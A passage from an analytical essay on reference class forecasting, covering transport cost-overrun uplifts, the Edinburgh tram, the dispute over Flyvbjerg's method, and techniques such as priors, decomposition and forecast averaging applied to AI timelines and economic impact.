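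3. Place the new project in that distribution. Without good evidence that it differs from the others, assume that it faces the same risks.

In 2004, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi used past cost overruns to calculate uplifts for the UK Department for Transport. Uplifts are percentages that planners should add to their estimates, and their size depends on how much risk of exceeding the new budget the funder will accept.

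| | Past projects | Uplift for a 50% risk | Uplift for a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |

Suppose planners estimate that a metro line will cost £300 million. Half of the past rail projects overran by more than 40%, so a budget with an even chance of being enough is £300 million × 1.40, or £420 million. A fifth overran by more than 57%. To reduce the risk of an overrun to 20%, the funder needs £300 million × 1.57, or £471 million. (Flyvbjerg's paper prints £504 million for this figure, apparently by mistake.)

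A government that pays for many projects can often accept the 50% risk, because savings on some help pay for overruns on others. But it should budget for the average overrun, which is higher than the median when a few projects go badly wrong. A city building a single metro has no savings from other projects to offset an overrun.

This difference is extreme for IT projects. The median project in the 2022 sample came in on budget, so accepting a 50% risk of overrun would require no uplift. Reducing the risk to 10% would require roughly doubling the budget. The fitted curve implies that reducing it to 1% would require about twelve times the original estimate. No sensible organisation would approve that budget, and it would do better to divide the project into smaller parts or make it easy to stop.

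### The Edinburgh tram

Edinburgh's planned tram Line 2 was the first project to use the UK uplifts. Its promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million in 2004 and added £64 million for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Arup, which reviewed the plan for a committee of the Scottish Parliament, applied the official rail uplifts to the base cost instead. This gave a forecast of £357 million with a 50% risk of overrun, or £400 million with a 20% risk. Arup thought even these figures were probably too low, because the uplifts were meant for projects ready for approval and Line 2 was at an earlier stage.

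That forecast can't be checked directly against the final cost, because a different scheme went ahead, Phase 1a, from the airport to Newhaven. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, describe how the tram's planners gradually abandoned the outside view. In 2005, the planners treated the tram as a standard civil engineering project. The evidence for that class came from just three projects, all roads. That class had a starting uplift of 44%, compared with 66% for non-standard projects. The planners then lowered the uplift to 24% because they were making progress in managing 237 identified risks.

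The final business case, in December 2007, had no separate allowance for optimism. The planners budgeted £498 million, including 15% for risk on the construction costs, and said they had a 90% chance of staying within it. The Department for Transport's 2004 figures implied that a rail project needed to add 68% to its estimated cost to be that certain. The planners' analysis was detailed, but its probabilities came from experts. Flyvbjerg and Budzier conclude that the analysis probably increased the optimism it was supposed to remove.

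The tram's budget was £512 million by the end of contract negotiations in 2008, including £31 million for risk. Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the final overrun at 52% in real terms. If they measured it from that budget, the tram cost about £780 million.

Whether the official uplifts would have been enough depends on how the planners applied them. Adding 57% to the whole budget gives £804 million, which would have covered the final cost. Adding it to the cost without the risk allowance, as Arup had done for Line 2, gives £755 million, which would not. Either result is compatible with a forecast that allows a 20% chance of overrun. (The line that opened in 2014 also stopped short of Newhaven, so the full route would probably have cost more.)

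The correction would have mattered because the Scottish Government and the city had committed only £545 million, and even the smallest of these corrected budgets, 40% above the cost without the risk allowance, was £673 million. The case for building the tram could have survived the higher costs. The planners expected benefits worth 1.77 times the costs, and a 52% cost increase would have reduced that ratio to about 1.16. But an error in the forecast benefits as large as the average error in rail passenger forecasts could have pushed the ratio below one.

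Flyvbjerg helped create the uplifts, so he was not a neutral judge of planners who had set them aside, but his report is fairly restrained. It says that the planners treated risk much as planners of comparable projects did at the time, and that the tram was not a freak event. Among 63 light rail projects in his database, 6% overran by at least 143%.

### The dispute over the method

The construction researchers Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked Flyvbjerg's work in 2018, calling some of his findings myths and "fake news". They argued that his original sample of 258 projects isn't representative of transport projects, and that changes in scope and complexity explain overruns better than bias does. They also objected to measuring overruns from the budget at the decision to build, which usually gives larger overruns than measuring from the later contract price.

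Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the right starting point for measuring an overrun depends on the question. Comparing the final cost with the contract price shows how well a builder kept to a bid, while comparing it with the earlier budget shows whether politicians had accurate information when they approved the project. This is convincing, but it makes an overrun hard to interpret without knowing which starting point was used.

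They had less success showing that the sample was sound. They agreed that it was unrepresentative but argued that it understates overruns, since organisations that keep good records probably manage projects better and others may hide their failures. That is plausible, but notorious projects may also attract more audits, which would make the sample overstate overruns. They also argued that the results are statistically significant, but significance can't correct a biased sample.

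The strongest evidence for Flyvbjerg and colleagues came from an earlier study by Love and his colleagues, which found that 95% of 58 Australian transport projects overran, even when measured from the contract price. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui had cited a report by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which found that most projects finished close to their announced costs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that Grattan had removed 56 of the 542 projects in its main dataset because their overruns were so large. Those projects are the most important evidence for measuring the risk of very large overruns.

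The two sides disagree less about causes than their language suggests. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that changes of scope lead to overruns, but say that the root cause is planners' repeated failure to allow for them. If railways regularly cost 40% more than planned, the next estimate should probably rise whether the cause was optimism or complexity. The explanation matters more when conditions change, because it affects whether past overruns are likely to continue.

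Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, review 61 articles about the method. Cantarelli had co-signed the 2018 reply, so the review's criticisms don't come from a hostile camp. It finds substantial support for the method, but the results vary a good deal:

| Projects studied | Result |
|---|---|
| 420 public buildings in Turkey | More accurate early on, though statistical models did better after the design stage |
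| 23 construction projects | More accurate than two standard methods |
| 110 transport projects in Iceland | No clear need for it, because existing estimates were already good |
| Nine American nuclear plants being dismantled | Mixed results, with the method doing better at high levels of certainty |
| 57 World Bank hydropower projects | Stopped some bad projects but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain |
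| One large Danish public project | No improvement in cost estimates |

The method seems to work best when planners have many similar projects to compare and their original estimates are consistently biased. Iceland's planners had little bias to correct. The hydropower result shows that accurately correcting cost estimates can still lead to a worse decision if it makes the funder reject projects whose benefits would have covered the overrun.

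The 2018 reply claims that a dozen independent evaluations support the method, but some of the studies it names are weaker than that suggests. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, one used simulated decisions instead of real projects, and another examined a single dam in Uganda. The most accurate forecasts in the simulated study combined the reference class with a model of the particular project, so a project's details can be useful once past projects have provided a starting point.

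Choosing the reference class remains the hardest part. A broad class such as "IT projects" includes jobs with little in common, while a narrow one may contain too few projects to show how extreme the outcomes can be. In a study of 52 projects, matching on more characteristics improved accuracy but left fewer projects in each class, which made the results less reliable. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) acknowledges that unfamiliar technologies make the choice harder. No one has built a commercial fusion power plant, so anyone planning one has to look for other projects that were equally new and complex. Forecasters of AI's wider effects face the same difficulty on a larger scale.

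Planners can also manipulate the correction. A sponsor who wants a final budget of £300 million and expects a 57% uplift can submit an estimate of £191 million. A larger budget can also encourage contractors to spend more. Cantarelli and colleagues therefore recommend that the people who apply the uplift be independent of those who made the estimate. In 2006, Flyvbjerg called for tight contracts and careful cost control alongside the uplifts.

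### Shifting and widening a forecast

Transport projects mostly cost more than estimated, with a long tail of very large overruns. This pattern of error differs from a clustering of estimates at the extremes. The appropriate correction is to shift the estimate in the direction of past errors and widen its range, which may move it further from the middle.

In the curriculum project, the middle of the team's guesses was 24 months, while the outside view gave at least 84 months, well above every guess. Averaging the most and least optimistic guesses would have produced a forecast that was far too low, because the whole team shared the same error. Kahneman and Tversky recommended moving a forecast towards the average of similar past cases, rather than the average of the forecasters' guesses.

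An uplift can increase the gap between two forecasts. Suppose one engineer thinks a railway will cost £300 million and another thinks £600 million. Splitting the difference gives £450 million. Applying the 40% rail uplift to each gives £420 million and £840 million, which widens the gap from £300 million to £420 million. The correction rests on the assumption that both engineers have left out the same kinds of trouble, and is not a reason to think that the true cost lies between their estimates.

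Forecasts for IT projects need a much wider range but almost the same median. The range has to include costs many times larger than the estimate. Actual costs average 1.8 times the estimate, but adding 80% to every budget would give most projects too much money and the worst ones far too little.

The direction of past errors is clear for railways but much less so for AI. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament underestimated what AI would be able to do. OpenAI overestimated how soon ChatGPT would have a billion weekly users, while Anthropic underestimated demand for its models. Applying the same correction to all AI forecasts would therefore make some of them worse. Before correcting a forecast, forecasters need to know whether forecasts of that kind have tended to be too high or too low.

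Correcting a forecast's cost or timing also does not directly change the estimated size of AI's effects. A hospital might take six years instead of three to install an AI system that then transforms its work. An economist should expect the benefit later and perhaps subtract the extra cost, but the delay alone is no reason to halve the eventual benefit.

### AI's own infrastructure

AI also depends on data centres, which are large construction projects as well as IT systems. The UK's 2004 guidance gave uplifts of 4% to 51% for buildings and 10% to 200% for IT, so the choice of class could change a forecast substantially. Neither class covers the power supply. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a study of 401 power plants and transmission projects in 57 countries, in which hydroelectric and nuclear plants had the largest increases in cost and time. A data centre that relies on a new nuclear plant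 could therefore be delayed even if its own construction goes well.

Announcements of investment can make capacity seem closer than it is. OpenAI's Stargate commitment is worth about $500 billion, but readers can't tell from that figure how much computing power will be running on a given date. A fair test for 2025 or 2026 would compare the megawatts a developer promised by a certain month with the megawatts available to working chips in that month. A finished building still without electricity would count as zero.

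The starting point matters here, as it does in Flyvbjerg's dispute with Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui. A developer may announce a site before securing a firm power supply or making a final decision to build. Measuring from the announcement would then combine late projects with projects that never started. Most of the projects that never started would be left out if we measured from the construction contract.

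Data centres can also open late even when nobody was optimistic about how long each part would take. Suppose the building, the power connection and the chips each have an even chance of being ready by 1 July, and their delays are independent. The centre needs all three, so it has a one in eight chance of opening by then. A developer that schedules the opening for 1 July because that is the median date for each part will usually be late.

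Total capacity can grow on schedule even when individual sites are delayed. *AI 2027* graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that computing power had grown mostly on schedule. A forecast of the total can allow for some late sites, and companies can move work to sites that open on time. A developer whose next model depends on a single site has less room for delay.

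## Methods for correcting all-or-nothing forecasts of AI

Forecasters of AI's impact lack the kind of record that railway planners use to correct budgets, in which dozens of finished railways show whether earlier budgets were too high or too low. They have to use a record from another field or change how they make the forecast. The available methods correct different errors, so one that reduces overconfidence about a date may not help a forecast that leaves out partial deployment.

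### How long earlier technologies took

Economists measure adoption lag as the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) found an average of 42 years for 25 technologies, and *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) found an average of 41 years for 31.

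These lags could restrain a forecaster who expects AI to change every economy within five years. Adding 41 years to 2022, when ChatGPT was released, gives 2063. But Fink and colleagues also found that the average lag fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000, and adding 15 years gives 2037. Using recent technologies instead of all major ones therefore makes the date 26 years earlier.

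An adoption lag ends when a technology arrives in a country, and generative AI has already arrived in most countries, so neither date forecasts AI's impact. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), over half of working-age people use AI in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but under 10% do in many poorer countries. Fink and colleagues separately estimate how intensively countries use a technology once they have it. Developing economies average 53% of the intensity of advanced ones.

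Surveys of workers come closer to measuring deployment. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, count the years from each technology's first usable product:

| | First usable product | Share of employed Americans using it at work |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 1977 | 25% after 7 years, 46% after 16 |
| Internet | 1995 | 16% after 2 years, 42% after 6 |
| Generative AI | 2019 | 33% after 5 years, 45% after 7 |

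AI has spread about as fast as the internet if we count from GPT-2, a language model that few people outside the field ever used. If we count from ChatGPT, AI reached 45% in about three and a half years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts from ChatGPT and concludes that AI has spread faster in the United States than the internet did.

Electricity suggests a much slower pace. In 1904, eight years after the Niagara transmission line opened, electric motors supplied only a tenth of factory power. Electricity took over 30 years to reach farm households after cities had it (Anthropic, 2025). Farms had to wait for power lines, whereas AI runs on computers and networks that most offices already own, so electricity is a poor guide to how soon office workers will try AI. It may be a better guide to how long firms will take to reorganise around it.

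Adoption lags also differ from the uplifts for railways, which measure forecasters' errors. A lag is the time between two dates and doesn't show what anyone predicted. Using the full railway method for AI would require many old forecasts of AI deployment with known outcomes, and a reason to expect the next forecast to err in the same direction. The diffusion studies don't attempt this. Applying a rail or IT uplift to an AI forecast is therefore an inference by analogy, not based on measured errors in AI forecasts.

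### Starting probabilities from past research efforts

Reference classes can also help estimate when AGI will arrive. The 13% chance by 2060 that Karnofsky compared with his own estimate comes from Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). A prior is a probability that someone holds before considering the detailed evidence. Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort researchers have put in and that they haven't built AGI.

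The simplest version treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Given 64 years of failure, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such problems, gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year, which Davidson rejects as far too high.

He replaces the 50% with a lower first-year chance, 1/N. In his preferred version, the chance of success in the next m years, after n years of failure, is

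m / (N + n + m − 1).

If N is 300, the chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. Davidson uses four reference classes to choose N. The table shows what each implies. Its third column is calculated from the formula.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3,000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% | Most informative |
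| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Below 8.9%, or below 4.2% | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% | Least informative |

The reference class that Davidson trusts most allows estimates that differ by more than a factor of 20. He lists 11 past successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, but the list is biased because he selected fields that succeeded. Of his reference classes, mathematical conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least.

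The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Davidson's central estimate is 4% when he counts years and 15% when he counts growth in the computing power used for AI. Combining several versions gives 8%, and he considers anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

The method counters the claim that decades of failure are strong evidence that AGI is far away. If the yearly chance of AGI starts at 1/300, 64 years of failure lower it only to 1/364. Anyone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must be relying mainly on a belief that AGI was always likely to take hundreds of years.

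Its main weakness is that it does not account for how good AI has become. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) lists this as a reason the near-term probabilities are too high, since AI systems at the time were far less capable than AGI. The same omission may now make them too low. Repeating the calculation at the end of 2025, with N still at 300, gives 11/379, or 2.9%. The estimate fell by nearly a third over five years, even though AI reached gold-medal performance at the mathematics olympiad in that time.

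Other reference classes can move a starting probability much further. Karnofsky considers the objection that this century is unlikely to be the most important one. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, a century picked at random has less than a one in ten million chance of being the most important. But if the most important century is the one that launches a stable galaxy-wide civilisation, and this will happen within the next thousand centuries, each of those centuries has about a one in a thousand chance, which is over 10,000 times higher. Both calculations are outside views that use no facts about AI.

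Kokotajlo thinks people should stop using the phrase "outside view" because its meaning has become too loose. *Taboo "Outside View"*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists methods he has heard called by that name, including extending a trend, deferring to experts and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. In the rest, people gain credibility from the good record of a method they aren't using. He doesn't object to reference classes themselves, and gives Davidson's four as an example of proper use.

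Kokotajlo's complaint about informal bias correction applies to all-or-nothing forecasts. A forecaster might predict 20% growth, remember that people exaggerate AI's impact, and lower the forecast to 10%. That forecaster has chosen the size of the change by intuition alone and considered only biases in one direction. Banning the phrase "outside view" may be excessive, since even a rough reference class could be better than none. But anyone who appeals to the outside view should be able to name the past cases they are relying on and say how many there are.

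### Forecasting one link at a time

Decomposition means forecasting capability first, then deployment given that capability, then impact given that deployment. It is meant to correct forecasts that derive impact directly from capability, without estimating deployment.

Splitting a forecast into steps achieves little if each step is a yes-or-no question. Karnofsky gives transformative AI about a two-thirds chance of arriving this century. If it arrives, he sees at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he sees at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can create a stable galaxy-wide civilisation. Multiplying the minimum figures gives about 17%. This suits his question of whether this could be the most important century, but the other 83% includes both a world where AI stalls and one where it transforms every industry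 under human control.

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate what share of a country's working time AI will save in 2036. That share is the product of three fractions: the share of work AI can do, the share of that work people use it for, and the share of time it saves when they do. In a yes-or-no version, each fraction is either 0% or 100%, with even odds. In a partial version, each has a 25% chance of being 20%, a 50% chance of being 50% and a 25% chance of being 80%.

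| Working time saved | Yes or no, independent | Partial, independent | Partial, with a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 87.5% | 15.6% | 25% |
| 5% to 20% | 0% | 73.4% | 50% |
| Over 20% | 12.5% | 10.9% | 25% |
| Average saving | 12.5% | 12.5% | 19.3% |

The first version allows only for AI that saves all working time or none, while the second puts nearly three quarters of the probability on savings between 5% and 20%. Both have the same average, so a finance ministry that asked only for the expected saving couldn't tell them apart.

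In the last column, the three fractions are all low, all middling or all high. Much of the probability returns to the extremes, although the extremes are now savings of 0.8% and 51%. Decomposition therefore doesn't have to push a forecast towards the middle. A forecaster who thinks very capable AI would deploy itself can give a higher estimate of deployment at each higher level of capability.

Deployment has mostly been partial. By October 2026, 24% of American firms with employees used AI in some part of their business, about half the share of workers who used it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives sector figures ranging from 18% in information to 1.4% in construction and agriculture.

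The speed of deployment can also change the impact. Esposito and Zhang, of the company micro1, simulate a lasting 50% improvement in the efficiency of AI computing, along with cheaper business creation. If the efficiency gain arrives all at once, paid working hours fall by 4.6% immediately. If it spreads over seven years, which they consider closer to the observed pace, hours dip by only 0.23% and recover after about seven years. A forecaster who was right about capability but ignored the time deployment takes could therefore overestimate the dip twentyfold.

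That result comes from a model, and the data can't yet confirm it. In data up to early 2026, Esposito and Zhang found no clear sign that American industries more exposed to language models had lost more jobs at existing workplaces. This fits their slow-deployment case, but they acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls.

Decomposition can mislead when a critic keeps adding steps, because each one lowers the combined chance. The result is too low if the critic ignores that success at one step makes the next more likely, or that other routes lead to the same outcome. Davidson divided AGI into several goals that researchers must all achieve. This lowered the chance of success in the first decades of research but barely changed the estimate for 2036, because the model made no assumption about how many goals researchers had already achieved.

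AI researchers' median date for the full automation of labour is 69 years later than their median date for machines that can do every task, which is a reason to at least forecast the two stages separately. Some of that gap may come from wording, since Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The gap also doesn't show that asking about the stages in sequence makes forecasts more accurate.

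### Letting forecasters describe the middle

Someone who expects an intermediate outcome can't report it if the questionnaire doesn't offer that answer. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) gave their own opinion that futures with both good and bad effects were more likely than extremely good or bad ones. The 15 experts in their study proposed research questions and methods, and didn't judge which future was likely. The paper also noted that most forecasts concerned human-level machines, with little effort to forecast other kinds of AI that could transform society.

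One remedy is to ask forecasters for the probability of every part of the range. For economic growth in the late 2040s, the intervals might be below 0%, 0–3%, 3–6%, 6–10%, 10–30% and above 30%. The answers could reveal a second peak at explosive growth, which the three quantiles in the March 2026 economic survey could not.

A list of ranges also pulls answers towards equal shares, the bias known as partition dependence. Researchers can estimate its size by randomly giving respondents different lists. Suppose one group sees three options, including explosive growth, and gives it an average of 16%. Another group sees six options and gives it 11%. If both groups put the same weight w on equal shares, the difference of five percentage points equals

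w × (1/3 − 1/6),

so w is 0.3. Equal shares then contributed 10 points to the first group's answer. Dividing the remaining 6 points by 0.7 gives 8.6%, an estimate of what respondents would have said without the bias.

This correction fails if the longer list reminded people of outcomes they had overlooked. In that case, 11% was the better answer and part of the difference wasn't bias. Naming too many intermediate outcomes can also push answers too far towards the middle.

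Conditional trees help forecasters find early events that would change their minds about a distant one. Each branch starts with a question that will have an answer soon. The forecaster estimates the chance of a "yes", then the probability of the distant event after a "yes" and after a "no". The average of those two probabilities, weighted by how likely each answer is, must equal the current forecast.

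Suppose a forecaster gives explosive growth by 2050 a 10% chance and considers two early questions:

| Early question | Chance of "yes" | Explosive growth if "yes" | Explosive growth if "no" | Average change in forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI beat today's best score on a coding test by 2028? | 90% | 10.5% | 5.5% | 0.9 points |
| Will AI do a third of the work in a large industry outside software by 2030? | 20% | 30% | 5% | 8 points |

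The question about deployment is nearly nine times as informative, even though the answer is probably "no". Real questions may be much less useful than this invented one. Answering the best question that the sceptics and the concerned found in their 2023 debate would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap between them.

Forecasts could branch on employment data to separate slow deployment of AI from no effect on payrolls. The two look alike in industry totals, but Esposito and Zhang expect slow deployment to show up first in the hiring of newcomers to exposed occupations. They cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. They also cite contrary evidence from Danish records, which ruled out effects on earnings and hours larger than 2% two years after adoption. A forecaster could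 therefore learn more from a question about young workers in 2028 than from one about total employment.

Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts conditional on policy, such as how timelines would change under different levels of investment. These forecasts need careful reading because forecasters may give catastrophe a higher probability with restrictions on AI than without them, even if they believe restrictions reduce the risk. This can happen if they expect governments to restrict AI mainly when progress looks dangerous.

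### Broad timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should spread their forecasts for transformative AI over a wide range of years, rather than having short or long timelines. He reasons that well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and that many of those experts give wide ranges themselves. Ord's median estimate is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that transformative AI arrives between 3 and 100 years from now.

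Even Kokotajlo, a well-known advocate of short timelines, has a broad distribution for when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI arrives by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord calculates that this distribution implies a 28% chance of arrival in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

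Ord recommends hedging against early arrival, when the world would be least prepared, while continuing work that takes years to produce results. For example, he thinks a book needs about five years to have a real effect and gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving sooner, so the book would probably be in time. He warns ministers against using wide uncertainty to justify choosing whichever date they like.

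Broad timelines are a good way to correct false precision about dates, but a forecast that uses them can still treat impact as all-or-nothing. Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Someone could spread their probability for that date over a century and still assume that little changes before it and everything changes after it. Ord compares such thresholds to a cloud on a mountain, which looks distinct from below but has no clear edge when climbers reach it. Forecasters could give a separate probability distribution for each of several thresholds, such as the years in which AI first adds one, five and twenty percentage points to annual growth.

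Expert disagreement is also an imperfect guide to how broad a distribution should be. The right range could be wider than the disagreement suggests if the experts rely on the same few trends, because they may all be wrong together. It could be narrower if some of them have worse evidence than others.

### Testing a policy against a sequence of events

Scenario planning explores a range of futures, while scenario scrutiny tests whether supporters of a particular policy can describe a plausible future in which that policy makes the world better. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends writing that future down and repeatedly asking what happens next. The writer should also check whether governments and companies, given their incentives, would act as the plan requires, and then change an assumption to see whether the plan still works.

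The method targets vague plans such as "win the race against China", which leaves out what the United States would do during its year in the lead. While writing a scenario of their own, the group's members wanted the two countries to agree to pause AI development. They realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story. The method's proponents are describing their own success here, but the example shows the kind of error that writing out the steps can expose.

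A commenter objected that leaders such as Donald Trump don't reliably follow their country's incentives. AI Futures Project replied that the test is only a sanity check, and that a plan may depend on a leader acting against those incentives as long as its authors explain why they expect it.

Testing a proposal against a scenario can also reinforce an all-or-nothing assumption if the scenario already contains one. AI Futures Project rejects retraining for displaced workers because AGI that automates all knowledge work could soon do their new jobs too. But retraining might pass the same test in a scenario where AI is only partially deployed.

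The group considers anchoring on one scenario perhaps the method's biggest risk. Writing a detailed scenario can also make its writers more confident, even if they glossed over the parts they didn't understand. The group therefore recommends writing many scenarios with different starting points. To correct all-or-nothing forecasts, at least one should describe partial deployment and run to the same year as the others.

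### How averaging can invent a middle

A planner who needs a single distribution must combine the forecasts of several people. Suppose two forecasters each give a bell curve for annual growth, one with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the other with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of three points.

The planner can average either the forecasters' probabilities, as in the earlier example of ten forecasters, or their quantiles. The two forecasters' medians here are 2% and 20%, so averaging the quantiles gives a combined median of 11%. Their 10th percentiles, 0.7% and 16.2%, average 8.4%, and the planner repeats this for every other quantile.

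| | Averaging probabilities | Averaging quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks | 2% and 20% | 11% |
| Mean | 11% | 11% |
| Median | 6.5% | 11% |
| 10% and 90% values | 1.2% and 22.5% | 8.4% and 13.6% |
| Chance of growth below 5% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Chance of growth from 9% to 13% | 0.5% | 68% |
| Chance of growth above 17% | 42% | 0.1% |

Averaging quantiles puts a 68% chance on growth between 9% and 13%. The first forecaster gives that range about a one in a trillion chance, and the second gives it a 1% chance. The combined forecast looks moderate and fairly confident, but that confidence comes entirely from the averaging method. The combined median also depends on the scale used, since averaging the two medians on a logarithmic scale would give 6.3% instead of 11%.

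A planner who averages the forecasters' probabilities can make the same mistake by reporting only the median. The median is 6.5%, which is 4.5 standard deviations from what either forecaster expects.

Averaging quantiles makes more sense when forecasters agree about how the world works and differ because of small measurement errors. If two surveyors estimate a bridge's length at 98 and 102 metres, 100 is a sensible estimate. Averaging their probabilities would count each surveyor's error as extra uncertainty about the length, and could make the combined range too wide. But the two growth forecasters may disagree about whether AI can replace nearly all human work, and if one of them is right, the average of their quantiles is probably wrong.

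Ord suggests that averaging the probabilities from three experts' timelines, those of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, would give a reasonable forecast. Their 2023 distributions had similar shapes and overlapped a great deal, so the combined distribution would be broad without separating into isolated peaks. The growth forecasts in the example barely overlap, and the combined forecast should make that clear to a planner.

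The choice could matter to an electricity planner in a country where demand grows in line with the economy. Over ten years, demand would rise by 22% at 2% growth and to more than six times its starting level at 20%. A grid built for 11% growth, the midpoint, would have 2.8 times today's capacity, which is more than double what the country would need at 2% growth and less than half what it would need at 20%. A planner who considered both peaks could build for the lower one and secure the land and permits for the higher one.
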